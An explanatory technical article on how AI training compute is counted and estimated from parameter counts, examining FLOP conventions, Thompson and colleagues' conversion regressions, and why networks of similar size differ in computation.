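# Estimating AI Training Compute from Parameter Counts, and the Bias from Incomplete Reporting

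## What is training compute, and which parts of it do papers report?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Please Report Your Compute* (2023), an opinion article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, gives about 700,000 FLOP for the Perceptron, a neural network from 1958, and up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The two figures differ by almost twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

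Forecasters want such figures because the other inputs to AI progress are hard to measure. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), usually cited as "AI and Compute", names algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of progress, and finds only compute "unusually quantifiable". Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, use compute as a proxy for progress and chart it for 123 milestone systems. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, reviewed 1,058 papers to find out how much extra computation each gain in accuracy had required, and how much further gains would require. Regulators use compute figures too. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold above which a model can count as posing systemic risk, and the European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations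 for providers of general-purpose AI models*, asks developers to estimate their compute to within 30%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that such thresholds need clear measurement standards.

However, most authors do not publish their training compute. *Please Report Your Compute* found that no award-winning paper at three large AI conferences in 2021 stated it unambiguously. Authors report parameter counts far more often, so researchers who track compute have tried to estimate it from those counts. Thompson and colleagues did this using a line fitted to models for which they knew both figures.

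### Parameters, passes and operations

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable constants, called parameters, whose number is usually written as N. Most parameters are weights. In a fully connected layer, the simplest kind, every input is linked to every output, and each link has its own weight. For each link, the network multiplies the input by the weight and adds the result to that output's sum. This operation is called a multiply-add and counts as two FLOP. A layer with 100 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 100,000 weights, so it needs 100,000 multiply-adds, or 200,000 FLOP, for each example.

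A forward pass takes one example through the network from input to output. The example may be an image or, in a language model, a token (a word or a piece of one). During training, the software compares the output with the desired answer. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the error. An update then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, normally after a batch of many examples. One run through the whole training set is an epoch.

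The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because each layer now requires two calculations. The software needs to know how the error depends on the layer's weights, in order to update them, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, in order to carry on to the layer before. Each of these is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a technical guide to language models, arrives in this way at two FLOP per parameter for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, puts the pieces together:

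**training compute ≈ forward-pass FLOP × 3 × examples × epochs**

The multiplier of 3 is an approximation that assumes a 2:1 ratio of backward to forward operations. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla, writing for Epoch AI, derived the ratio layer by layer and found that it can lie anywhere between 1:1 and 3:1. The first layer has nothing before it, so it needs only one of the two backward calculations, and a network with nearly all its weights in that layer has a ratio close to 1:1. Very small batches raise the ratio towards 3:1 because the software updates the weights after every few examples. For deep networks trained with large batches, which are normal today, the ratio is close to 2:1. Hobbhahn and Sevilla also measured the ratio with a profiler, a program that counts operations as they run, but it missed some operations and counted others twice, so the derivation is better evidence for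 the figure. The appendices of Epoch AI's guide still use an older multiplier of 3.5, which gives estimates about 17% higher.

### A worked example

One example is a network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and 100 outputs. The table leaves out minor items, such as the constant each unit adds to its sum.

| Layer | Weights | Forward pass (FLOP) | Backward pass (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
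| 100 to 1,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 to 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 1,000 to 100 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Total | 1,200,000 | 2,400,000 | 4,600,000 |

The exact sum is 7.0 million FLOP per example. Tripling the forward pass gives 7.2 million, which is 3% too high because the first layer takes less than three times its forward-pass compute. Training on 50,000 examples for 20 epochs requires a million passes, or about 7.2 × 10¹² FLOP, which is 7,200 gigaflops (billions of FLOP).

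The updates add little to the training compute here. The simplest update method takes two FLOP per weight, which adds about 0.3% with batches of 100 examples. Adam, which is popular but more elaborate, takes about 18 FLOP per weight by Hobbhahn and Sevilla's count and would add 3%. The number of epochs matters much more. Training for 40 epochs instead of 20 doubles the training compute, while the network still has 1.2 million parameters and a forward pass still takes 2.4 million FLOP.

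### Three quantities under one name

Authors use the word "compute" for at least three different things. Per-pass compute is the work of running one example through the network once. Training compute is the total of that work over every pass. Hardware burden, a term from Thompson and colleagues, is an estimate made by multiplying the number of processors, the rate at which each can calculate, and the duration of training.

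AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won a major competition in 2012, shows how much the three can differ. By OpenAI's figures, its forward pass takes 0.75 billion multiply-adds, or 1.5 × 10⁹ FLOP. Its developers trained it for 90 epochs on 1.2 million images, which by the formula above comes to just under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training ran for five to six days on two graphics processors, which at peak speed could have performed about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that time. The hardware burden is about three times the training compute because processors spend much of their time waiting for data and rarely run at their peak.

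Peak speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second, whereas FLOP is a number of operations. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, complain that many papers write "FLOPS" for both, especially in computer vision. Thompson and colleagues also use "gigaflops" for both, as a speed when describing a graphics processor and as an amount when converting network size into operations.

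Papers usually report only part of the information needed to calculate training compute. Thompson and colleagues collected 166 models that researchers had tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They could establish the per-pass compute of 62 models and the hardware burden of 43, with 35 models in both groups. Neither measure is training compute, because the per-pass figure omits the number of passes and the hardware figure omits the share of peak speed that the processors reached.

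Even stated totals differ in what they include. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the rules for its database, counts pretraining (the long first phase of training on general data) but records fine-tuning (the later adjustment to particular tasks) in a separate column. The European Commission counts both for models that may pose systemic risk, along with the forward passes developers run to generate their own training data, including data they later discard. It leaves out failed experiments and safety tests.

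### How a factor of six arises

Two differences in counting can make published per-pass figures for the same network disagree. The first is whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two. Chip makers count it as two, and Epoch AI and Desislavov and colleagues follow them. Others count it as one, partly because modern chips carry it out as a single instruction. *A Highly Effective Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that there is "no clear consensus" and counts it as one. Desislavov and colleagues found that computer vision papers usually count it as one, so they double the figures they take from those papers.

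The other difference is whether a "pass" includes the backward pass, since including it triples the figure. Thompson and colleagues' labels are unclear about this. They describe computation as "per network pass" in a heading of their supplement and "per network update" in the regression tables, although an update requires a backward pass and a pass need not include one.

The ResNet paper, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, gives a real case. It describes a network of 34 layers as needing "3.6 billion FLOPs (multiply-adds)", two units that differ by a factor of two under the chip makers' convention. For the version with 152 layers the paper gives 11.3 billion. Depending on the convention, the same network could appear in a dataset with any of four values:

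| ResNet, 152 layers, one image | Forward pass only | Forward and backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| In multiply-adds | 11.3 billion | 33.9 billion |
| In FLOP | 22.6 billion | 67.8 billion |

Reading the 11.3 billion as the full compute for training on one image gives an error of a factor of six. Papers follow different conventions, so a dataset that mixes them has extra scatter, and possibly a false trend if the conventions changed over the years. If every paper followed the same convention, the mistake would change all estimates by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Counts also disagree for other reasons. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) compares published counts for networks such as AlexNet and finds that they differ by a factor of two to four for the same network.

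### What a parameter count leaves open

Suppose that the counting is consistent and that a paper gives only the number of parameters. Two terms of the formula are then missing.

One is the number of operations per pass. This was twice the number of parameters in the fully connected network above, but that ratio does not hold in general. Image networks commonly apply the same weights at many positions in a picture. Desislavov and colleagues point out that a higher image resolution therefore increases the number of operations without adding parameters.

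The other is the number of passes, about which a parameter count contains no information at all. The European Commission works out two cases in an annex to its guidelines. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, which its developers trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another with only 600 million parameters took about 1.3 × 10²³, because its developers used 36 trillion tokens. The smaller model has less than a sixth of the parameters and needed 1.7 times the compute. (Both estimates multiply parameters by tokens by six, the form that the formula takes for most language models.)

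### Straight lines on logarithmic scales

A parameter count may still be informative on average, if larger networks tend to need more operations. Researchers measure this tendency by fitting a regression line, usually on logarithmic scales, where each unit is a tenfold increase. On linear scales, a few very large models would leave all the others crowded into a corner of the chart.

On a chart with two logarithmic axes, a straight line means that one quantity grows as a power of the other, and the slope is that power. If operations were plotted against parameters, ten times the parameters would go with ten times the operations at a slope of 1, and with a hundred times at a slope of 2. Each point's vertical distance from the line is its residual, and the fitted line is the one that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals. Because the scale is logarithmic, a residual represents the ratio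 of the true value to the prediction. A residual of 0.3 means the true value is about twice the prediction, and −1 means it is a tenth of it.

R² is the share of the variation in the quantity on the vertical axis that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average. In their main analysis of ImageNet, Thompson and colleagues plotted the error rates of 51 models against per-pass compute and found a slope of −0.11, so ten times the computation was associated with an error rate about 22% lower. R² was 0.43, so more than half of the variation in the logarithm of the error rate reflected other factors or mistakes in measuring computation.

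R² compares the residuals with the spread of the data, so predictions for single models can still be inaccurate when R² is high. For example, if the compute of models in a set typically lies a factor of ten above or below the average, a line with an R² of 0.9 will typically be wrong by a factor of two for any one of them.

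## How does a regression turn a parameter count into gigaflops?

Thompson and colleagues used a line, called a conversion regression, to estimate gigaflops from network size. Statisticians call this kind of gap-filling imputation. The first version of the paper, from July 2020, relies on this regression for its main ImageNet result. The 2022 revision uses a different measure of computation and a different conversion.

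### The procedure in 2020

The authors searched a preprint server for papers on each benchmark, read them by hand, and checked the results against Papers with Code, a website where researchers post their code and scores. From each paper they tried to extract the model's error rate, its parameter count, its operations (in FLOP or multiply-adds), the number of epochs, and the type, number and running time of the processors. They made ImageNet their main case because it had the most data and the longest history. The ImageNet search produced 127 of the 1,058 papers and 166 models, most of them with incomplete data.

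The per-pass analysis then had four steps:

1. Take the ImageNet models for which both size and gigaflops are available.
2. Fit a line through them.
3. For each model with a size but no gigaflops, find its size on the line and read off the gigaflops.
4. Regress the error rate on gigaflops, with both axes logarithmic.

The main text hardly mentions the third step. It describes the operations in a pass as "also measurable using multiply-adds or the number of parameters", as if the three were interchangeable. The regression appears only in the supplement.

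The fourth step gave the slope of −0.11, with an R² of 0.43 across 51 models. Thompson and colleagues define performance as one divided by the error rate, so computation grows as performance to the power of 1/0.11, or about 9. Halving the error rate therefore takes 2⁹, or about 500, times as much computation. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error rate could take between 130 and 15,000 times as much computation.

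They compare the exponent with a theoretical minimum of 4. Statistical theory implies that prediction error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the error takes at least four times as many examples. If the network has to grow in proportion to its data, it also needs four times the parameters. Training computation scales with the product of the two, so it rises by a factor of sixteen, or 2⁴. An exponent of 9 is far above this minimum, which they take as a sign that large gains in efficiency might be possible.

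The supplement reports several tests of the result. Adding the year of publication to the regression raises R² to 0.55 and leaves the slope at −0.11. In that fit, three years of progress improve performance about as much as a tenfold increase in computation. A version in which computation rises exponentially with performance fits less well, with an R² of 0.36. A line through the best 10% of models at each level of computation, instead of the average model, gives an exponent of 11. All of these tests use the same gigaflops figures, including the converted ones, so none of them tests the conversion.

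The paper's best-known forecasts probably do not depend on this regression. In the more optimistic of two projections, cutting the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% to 5% takes about 10⁵ times more computing. That is a 2.3-fold reduction in error, and an exponent of 9 would give an increase of only about 1,800 times (2.3⁹). But Thompson and colleagues also ran a separate regression on hardware burden, using 13 ImageNet models, and found an exponent of about 14. Since 2.3¹⁴ is about 116,000, the projection evidently comes from the hardware-burden regression.

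### What the 2020 paper leaves out

The supplement shows the conversion line in a chart, but its text gives no equation, slope or R². It also does not state how many models the authors used to fit the line or how many they converted with it.

The paper's other counts do not show whether converted models make up a small or large share of the 51 in the error regression. The data summary lists 62 ImageNet models with known computation. If those were all models with directly reported operations, adding converted models should have brought the total above 62. Either the 62 already include conversions, or the authors dropped some models without saying why.

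The direction of the fit is also unclear. Regressing A on B normally means predicting A from B, so the supplement's phrase "regressing network size on gigaflops" literally describes a line that predicts size, which the authors would have had to invert to get gigaflops. They may equally have used the phrase loosely and predicted gigaflops from size, which is the natural choice for the purpose. The two procedures give different lines unless the points fit perfectly, because least squares minimizes errors only in the quantity being predicted.

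Code would answer these questions. The 2022 revision promises the code for its own analysis, at an address that it marks "under construction".

### A worked fit on ten networks

Other published data can show how such a conversion behaves. Desislavov and colleagues list the parameters and forward-pass operations of image networks released from 2012 onwards. They took the figures from the original papers where possible, and otherwise from later papers, code libraries or a program that counts operations. The first ten networks in the table below are from 2012 to 2015. The fit excludes the last three.

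| Network | Parameters (millions) | Published gigaflops per forward pass | Predicted, line through ten networks | Predicted, line without AlexNet and ZFNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61 | 1.42 | 10.7 | 18.9 |
| ZFNet | 62.4 | 2.34 | 10.8 | 19.3 |
| VGG-16 | 138 | 31.0 | 17.5 | 37.3 |
| VGG-19 | 144 | 39.3 | 17.9 | 38.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 6.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| BN-Inception | 11.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
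| Inception V3 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 15.2 | 8.9 | 14.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 22.6 | 10.6 | 18.7 |
| *MobileNet* | 4.2 | 1.14 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| *ConvNeXt-Base* | 88.6 | 30.7 | 13.4 | 25.8 |
| *EfficientNet-L2* | 480 | 1,040 | 37 | 105 |

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the parameters in millions, and y the logarithm of the gigaflops. Over the ten networks, x averages 1.599 and y averages 0.917. The least-squares slope is the sum of (x − 1.599)(y − 0.917) divided by the sum of (x − 1.599)², which is 1.011 / 1.683, or 0.60. The line passes through the point of averages, so its intercept is 0.917 − 0.60 × 1.599, or about −0.04:

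**log₁₀(gigaflops) = −0.04 + 0.60 × log₁₀(millions of parameters)**

By this line, ten times the parameters go with about four times the operations. R² is 0.27. The typical residual is 0.45, a factor of 2.8 in either direction. (It is the square root of the sum of squared residuals divided by eight, the number of networks minus the two fitted constants.)

AlexNet and ZFNet account for most of the regression's error. AlexNet has 61 million parameters and ResNet-152 has 60 million, but ResNet-152 needs 16 times as many operations. A regression on parameter count alone gives them nearly the same estimate, which here is about 7.5 times too high for AlexNet and 2.1 times too low for ResNet-152.

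The fit is much tighter without AlexNet and ZFNet, the two oldest networks. The line through the other eight has a slope of 0.83, an R² of 0.97 and a typical residual of 0.08, a factor of 1.2. But for AlexNet it predicts 18.9 gigaflops, 13 times the published 1.42, with a 95% prediction interval of about 12 to 31. R² measures how well the line fits the models used to draw it, so it is a poor guide to the line's accuracy for models of another generation or design.

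The slope also depends on which variable the regression predicts. Predicting size from gigaflops and then inverting the line, instead of predicting gigaflops from size, raises the slope from 0.60 to 2.2 with all ten networks, but only from 0.83 to 0.86 with the eight.

A larger sample falls between the two cases. For convolutional networks, the same type as all ten networks, Desislavov and colleagues report a correlation of 0.772 between parameters and FLOP, which gives a straight-line fit an R² of about 0.60. For transformers, a newer design, they report a correlation of 0.994. The quality of a conversion regression therefore depends heavily on which networks it includes, and Thompson and colleagues do not list theirs.

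### Predicting a network left out

ConvNeXt-Base, with 88.6 million parameters, is within the range of sizes used for the fit, so it can test the line. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, lists it at 15.36 gigaflops. PyTorch's figure for AlexNet, 0.71 gigaflops, is exactly half the one in Desislavov and colleagues' list, which indicates that PyTorch counts a multiply-add as one operation. In the units of the fit, ConvNeXt-Base therefore needs 30.7 gigaflops. The ten-network line predicts 13.4, which is close to PyTorch's unconverted figure but too low by a factor of 2.3 after conversion.

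Even that error is small compared with the line's uncertainty. With so few points and so much scatter, the 95% prediction interval for ConvNeXt-Base runs from about 1 to 180 gigaflops. The eight-network line does better, predicting 25.8 gigaflops with an interval from 16 to 43. For MobileNet, at the other end of the scale, both lines predict almost twice the actual figure.

Extrapolating to larger networks is riskier. The most accurate ImageNet system in the 2020 paper, NoisyStudent, used EfficientNet-L2, which Thompson and colleagues list at 480 million parameters, more than three times the size of any network in the fit. Desislavov and colleagues put its forward pass at 1,040 gigaflops. The ten-network line predicts 37 gigaflops, and the eight-network line, which fits better, predicts 105, about a tenth of their figure. Thompson and colleagues may have had the actual figure for this network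 and not needed to convert it. But the largest models matter most to a study of how computation grows, and they are the most likely to fall outside the range of the networks used to fit a line.

Converted figures behave differently from reported ones in the last step of the method, which regresses error rates on gigaflops. Each converted model lies exactly on the conversion line, without the scatter of the reported ones, so its gigaflops figure depends only on its parameter count. It therefore provides evidence only of how error varies with size, and the conversion line determines how that becomes a relation with computation. A steeper conversion line spreads the same sizes over a wider range of gigaflops, which flattens the slope of the error regression and raises the exponent.

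### The 2022 revision

In 2022, Thompson and colleagues enlarged the review to 1,527 papers and switched from measuring the operations in a single pass to measuring the total over all of training, which they call network operations. They calculated this total by adding the operations for pretraining, training and fine-tuning, and they doubled any figure that a paper reported in multiply-adds. They do not state in their definition whether a pass includes the backward pass, but this would not affect the slope if they treated every model alike. The revised supplement no longer describes a conversion from size, and the number of models in the main regression equals the number listed with known network operations.

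| ImageNet, main regression | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Models collected | 166 | 208 |
| Lowest error rate in the data | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Measure of computation | One pass | Whole of training |
| Models in the regression | 51 | 80 |
| Slope | −0.11 | −0.082 |
| Exponent (95% interval) | 9 (7 to 13.9) | 12.1 (10.6 to 14.1) |
| R² | 0.43 | 0.71 |

Halving the error rate now appears to take over 4,000 times as much computation, with an interval from about 1,500 to 17,500. The running text gives an exponent of 12.5 and a factor of over 5,000 because it rounds the slope to −0.08 before inverting it. Adding a time trend raises the exponent to 15.5 and R² to 0.82, whereas in the 2020 version it left the slope unchanged.

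### A second conversion, from operations to hardware

The revision also uses a regression to convert between two measures of computation. Thompson and colleagues chose hardware burden as their main measure because papers outside image classification more often describe their equipment than their operations. For ImageNet, however, 80 models had network operations, 36 had hardware burden and only 11 had both. They fitted a line relating the two measures, with an R² of 0.84, and used it to estimate hardware burden for models that had only network operations.

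This conversion starts from better information than the one in 2020. Network operations already include the length of training, so the remaining unknown is roughly the fraction of their peak speed that the processors reached. Thompson and colleagues name several sources of scatter. Authors report training times imprecisely and seldom state the numerical precision of their calculations, which affects a processor's peak speed. Some also confuse multiply-adds with FLOP.

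However, the regression uses only 11 models, and the text gives R² and the significance level but not the slope. With 11 points and an R² of 0.84, the 95% confidence interval for the slope extends about a third of the estimate in either direction. If the estimate were 0.9, for example, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.2.

Unlike in 2020, the published counts are enough to estimate how many data points were converted. Of the 80 models with network operations, 11 also had hardware burden, which leaves 69 to convert. Adding the 36 that had hardware burden gives 105, and the ImageNet hardware-burden regression has 104 points, so about two thirds of them are conversions. The exponent is 10.8, close to the 12.1 from network operations, but this agreement is weak confirmation, since most models in the hardware regression were included only because their network operations were known.

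Thompson and colleagues also used the ImageNet line for MS COCO, a benchmark for object detection, in which a model has to locate and name the objects in a picture. Thirteen detection models had known hardware burden, seven had known network operations, and none had both. The researchers therefore could not fit a separate line, so they converted the seven with the ImageNet line and ran the regression on all 20 models. This assumes that detection models use their hardware about as efficiently as classification models do, which cannot be checked without a detection model that has both figures. The regression gave an exponent of 16, compared with about 50 in the 2020 version. The conversion may have contributed to the change, but so may other differences in the data, since the number of detection models with known hardware burden fell from 33 in the first version to 13 in the second.

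The second conversion affects the forecasts in a way the first did not. The revised projection for ImageNet is that cutting the error rate from 9% to 5% takes 567 times more computing. That is a reduction by a factor of 1.8, and 1.8 to the power of 10.8 is about 570, so the projection evidently uses the hardware-burden regression, in which two thirds of the points are converted.

### Why the exponent changed

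The version without the size conversion has a higher exponent (12 rather than 9) and a higher R² (0.71 rather than 0.43). The two versions also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that the conversion caused the difference.

The 2022 sample has more ImageNet models and a lower best error rate than the earlier one, and the authors seem to have applied different rules for what counts as known. Yet the number of models with hardware burden fell from 43 to 36, and the number with both measures fell from 35 to 11. The authors do not explain the drop.

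The measure is also different, and this alone could explain the higher exponent, without any conversion error. If models with ten times the operations per pass tend to use roughly 20 times the operations in training, because their developers also train them for longer or on more data, then the same improvement in error is spread over a wider range of compute. A slope of −0.11 per tenfold increase in per-pass compute then becomes about −0.08 per tenfold increase in total training compute.

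One figure in the revision could separate the effects, but it is unclear how Thompson and colleagues obtained it. To compare their results with those of other scaling studies, they went back to operations per pass and gave the exponent for the field as 12.2. If they refitted the line for this comparison, the change of measure made almost no difference, and the new sample or the missing conversion must explain the rise. But they may have carried the figure over from total operations, since inverting the slope of −0.082 for that measure also gives 12.2.

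The rise may not be real, because the two confidence intervals mostly overlap and the 2022 estimate of 12.1 lies inside the 2020 interval.

To isolate the effect of the size conversion, someone would have to rerun the 2020 regression on the same models and the same per-pass measure, with and without the converted figures. The project's website, MIT CSAIL's *The Computation Limits of Deep Learning*, links to a database and invites readers to correct errors, but the 2020 paper does not identify which of its 51 gigaflops figures came from the conversion.

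## Why can two models of the same size need very different amounts of computation?

The number of operations in a forward pass depends on how many weights the network has and how often it uses each one. A network that uses every weight once needs 2 FLOP per weight, and one that uses every weight 100 times needs 200. Differences in reuse account for much of the scatter when operations are plotted against model size. Some networks also do arithmetic that involves no stored weights.

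### Fully connected and convolutional layers

A fully connected layer uses each weight once per example. With n inputs and m outputs, it has nm parameters and needs 2nm FLOP per example, or 2 FLOP per parameter, whatever its size.

Convolutional layers, which do most of the work in many image networks, reuse their weights. Such a layer consists of filters, small blocks of weights that the network applies at one position of the image after another, computing a weighted sum each time. The image has several channels. In the first layer these are red, green and blue, and in later layers they are the outputs of earlier filters. Suppose that a layer has D filters, each K pixels wide and K pixels high, that they cover C channels, and that each filter fits in P positions. The count then goes as follows:

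1. One filter has K² × C weights, so the layer has D × K² × C.
2. At one position, a filter uses each of its weights once, which takes K² × C multiply-adds.
3. Over all positions, the filter needs P × K² × C multiply-adds.
4. All D filters together need P × D × K² × C, or twice that in FLOP.

**forward-pass FLOP = 2 × P × D × K² × C = 2 × P × parameters**

The number of positions depends on the stride S, which is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. In *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017) give the number of positions for a filter K pixels wide on an image W pixels wide as (W − K + S) / S. P is this number multiplied by the corresponding one for the height. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, which cover 3 channels and move 4 pixels at a time over an image of 227 × 227 pixels. Each filter has 55 positions in each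 direction, so P is 3,025. The layer has 34,848 weights but needs 211 million FLOP, or 6,050 per weight.

The documentation of Epoch AI's database has a different formula for an image of H × W pixels: 2 × H² × W² × C × D / S². This must be a misprint, because the formula leaves out the filter size. For AlexNet's first layer, it gives 96 billion FLOP, about 450 times too many. Replacing H² × W² with H × W × K² makes it match the derivation above, except that it approximates the number of positions, which makes the result 6% too high in this case.

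A fully connected layer is the special case where the filter is as large as the image. The filter fits in only one position, so P is 1 and the ratio falls to 2.

### AlexNet and ResNet-50

AlexNet has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50 but needs less than a fifth of the operations. Sze and colleagues' breakdown by type of layer shows why:

| | AlexNet, weights | AlexNet, multiply-adds | ResNet-50, weights | ResNet-50, multiply-adds |
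|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 2.3 million | 666 million | 23.5 million | 3,860 million |
| Fully connected layers | 58.6 million | 58.6 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Total | 61 million | 724 million | 25.5 million | 3,900 million |

AlexNet needs about 24 FLOP per parameter and ResNet-50 about 300. The difference comes from AlexNet's fully connected layers, which contain 96% of its weights but do only 8% of its computation. One of these layers connects a 6 × 6 grid of 256 channels to 4,096 outputs, which takes 38 million weights. ResNet-50 reduces each channel to one number before its only fully connected layer, so that layer needs just 2 million weights. The convolutional layers don't explain the difference, since AlexNet uses each of its convolutional weights about 290 times and ResNet-50 only 164 times.

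*Accelerating CNN inference on FPGAs* (2018), a survey of hardware for image networks, has the same breakdown for seven networks. The last column below is calculated from its figures.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Share in fully connected layers | Forward-pass FLOP per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61 | 96% | 24 |
| VGG-16 | 138 | 90% | 225 |
| VGG-19 | 144 | 86% | 272 |
| GoogLeNet | 7.0 | 15% | 452 |
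| ResNet-50 | 25.5 | 8% | 303 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.4 | 5% | 341 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 3% | 377 |

The number of multiply-adds per weight varies by a factor of 19 across all seven networks, but by only 1.24 among the three ResNets. It rises slightly within the family because ResNet-101 is ResNet-50 with extra layers at a stage where the image has shrunk to a grid of 14 × 14 positions. The additional 18.9 million weights bring 3.71 billion more multiply-adds, or 196 per weight, one for each position in the grid.

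Two networks can also have similar ratios for different reasons. VGG-16 has even more fully connected weights than AlexNet, but it uses each of its convolutional weights about 1,040 times, so its overall ratio is fairly close to ResNet-50's.

### Image size

In the formula, computation also depends on image resolution. Doubling the input image's width and height gives each filter about four times as many positions but leaves the number of weights unchanged. ResNet-50 would then need about 15.4 billion multiply-adds, almost exactly as many as VGG-16, though it has less than a fifth as many parameters.

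Desislavov and colleagues cite a rule that a convolutional network's operations grow in proportion to its depth, the square of its width (the number of channels) and the square of the input resolution. (They print the three terms as a sum, but the terms should be multiplied.) Parameters also grow with depth and the square of width, but not with resolution, so operations per parameter grow with the square of the resolution. They still found a roughly straight line between parameters and operations on logarithmic scales, which they attribute to designers' habit of increasing depth, width and resolution together. The line would shift if designers changed that habit. EfficientNet-L2, the largest network in the table for the worked fit above, needs about 2,170 FLOP per parameter, seven times as many as ResNet-50.

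Resolution can also cause an error even when the number of operations is known. Desislavov and colleagues record the operations at the resolution developers used to test each network, which suits their study of inference. Developers sometimes train at a different resolution, and an estimate of training compute needs the number of operations at that resolution. Papers do not always make clear which resolution their figures refer to.

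### Sequence length in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks, the standard design for language before transformers, read a sequence one step at a time and apply the same weights at every step. Processing a sequence of q steps therefore takes up to 2q FLOP per parameter.

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, derive this for language models built from LSTMs, a common type of recurrent layer. With l layers of h units each and a vocabulary of v words, they approximate the two totals as:

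**parameters ≈ 8h²l + 2hv**

**forward-pass FLOP ≈ q × (16h²l + 2hv)**

The first term in each line covers the recurrent layers, where every weight takes 2 FLOP per step. The second covers two tables of h × v weights, one at the input and one at the output. Only the output table requires arithmetic, so the two tables average 1 FLOP per weight. As h grows, the recurrent layers hold a larger share of the weights, and the ratio of computation to parameters approaches 2q. With two layers and a vocabulary of 50,000, the ratio rises from 1.1q at 1,000 units to 1.6q at 8,000. Small models therefore depart from a straight-line relationship between computation and parameter count, even within one family.

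Hestness and colleagues then measured the ratio for five kinds of model. They made each model larger in stages and counted its operations with a profiler over 100 to 500 training steps. In every case the operations grew linearly with the number of parameters once the model had passed 30 to 100 million, but the slopes differed:

| Type of model | Training FLOP per parameter, one example | Implied uses of each weight |
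|---|---|---|
| Translation | 149 | 25 |
| Language, by word | 481 | 80 |
| Speech recognition | 775 | 129 |
| Language, by character | 900 | 150 |
| Image classification (ResNet) | 1,111 | 185 |

These figures include the backward pass, so each use of a weight takes 6 FLOP instead of 2, and dividing by 6 gives the last column. The results fit the reuse explanation well. The character models read 150 characters at a time, and the 185 uses for ResNets are close to the 188 calculated from the published counts for ResNet-152. The speech models are an apparent exception, since they read 300 steps but use each weight only 129 times. This is probably because they merge neighbouring steps between layers, so the later layers see shorter sequences.

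The growth is linear partly because of how Hestness and colleagues enlarged the models. They added layers and channels to the ResNets and widened the layers of the recurrent networks, which changes the number of weights but not how often the network uses each one. They note that the slope depends on input shape, sequence length and architecture. Most of their coefficients describe recurrent designs that transformers have since replaced, so the table is relevant today mainly for the range of its coefficients, a factor of 7.5.

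The range also depends on what counts as one example. The character models need 900 FLOP per parameter for each sequence, but 6 for each character. If a dataset listed some models per sequence and others per token, networks that do the same work would therefore appear to differ by a factor of 100 or more.

### Attention and context length

Transformers use most weights once per token, so the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. They also compare each token with the others in its context, the text that the model takes into account. This step, called attention, multiplies calculated values by one another instead of by stored weights, so it adds operations without adding parameters.

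*Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) gives the number of multiply-adds per token in the attention part of a transformer as:

**L × (4d² + 2Td)**

L is the number of layers, d the width of the network and T the number of tokens in the context. The first term comes from four weight matrices of d × d, and the second from the comparisons. A conventional layer has another 8d² weights outside its attention part, or 12d² in all, so the comparisons cost as much as all the weights together when T is six times d. For a network 4,096 units wide, that happens at about 25,000 tokens. At 2,048 tokens the comparisons add 8%, and at a million tokens they would take about 40 times as many operations as the weights. (In a model that reads from left to right, tokens attend only to earlier ones, which halves the average during training.)

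This term was small enough to ignore when contexts were short. It can't be estimated well from context length alone, because many developers of long-context models now use designs that limit it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that with a context of a million tokens, the company's V4 Pro model needs only 27% as many FLOP per token as its earlier V3.2, although V4 Pro uses more parameters for each token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a later model from the company needs only a quarter more FLOP to generate a token when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

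Both reports give less weight to operations at lower numerical precision, and the second counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. Epoch AI does not adjust for precision, so these figures are not comparable with those in its database. Context length can also change during training. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on sequences of 64,000 tokens for the first 34 trillion of its 45 trillion training tokens, then extended them to a million.

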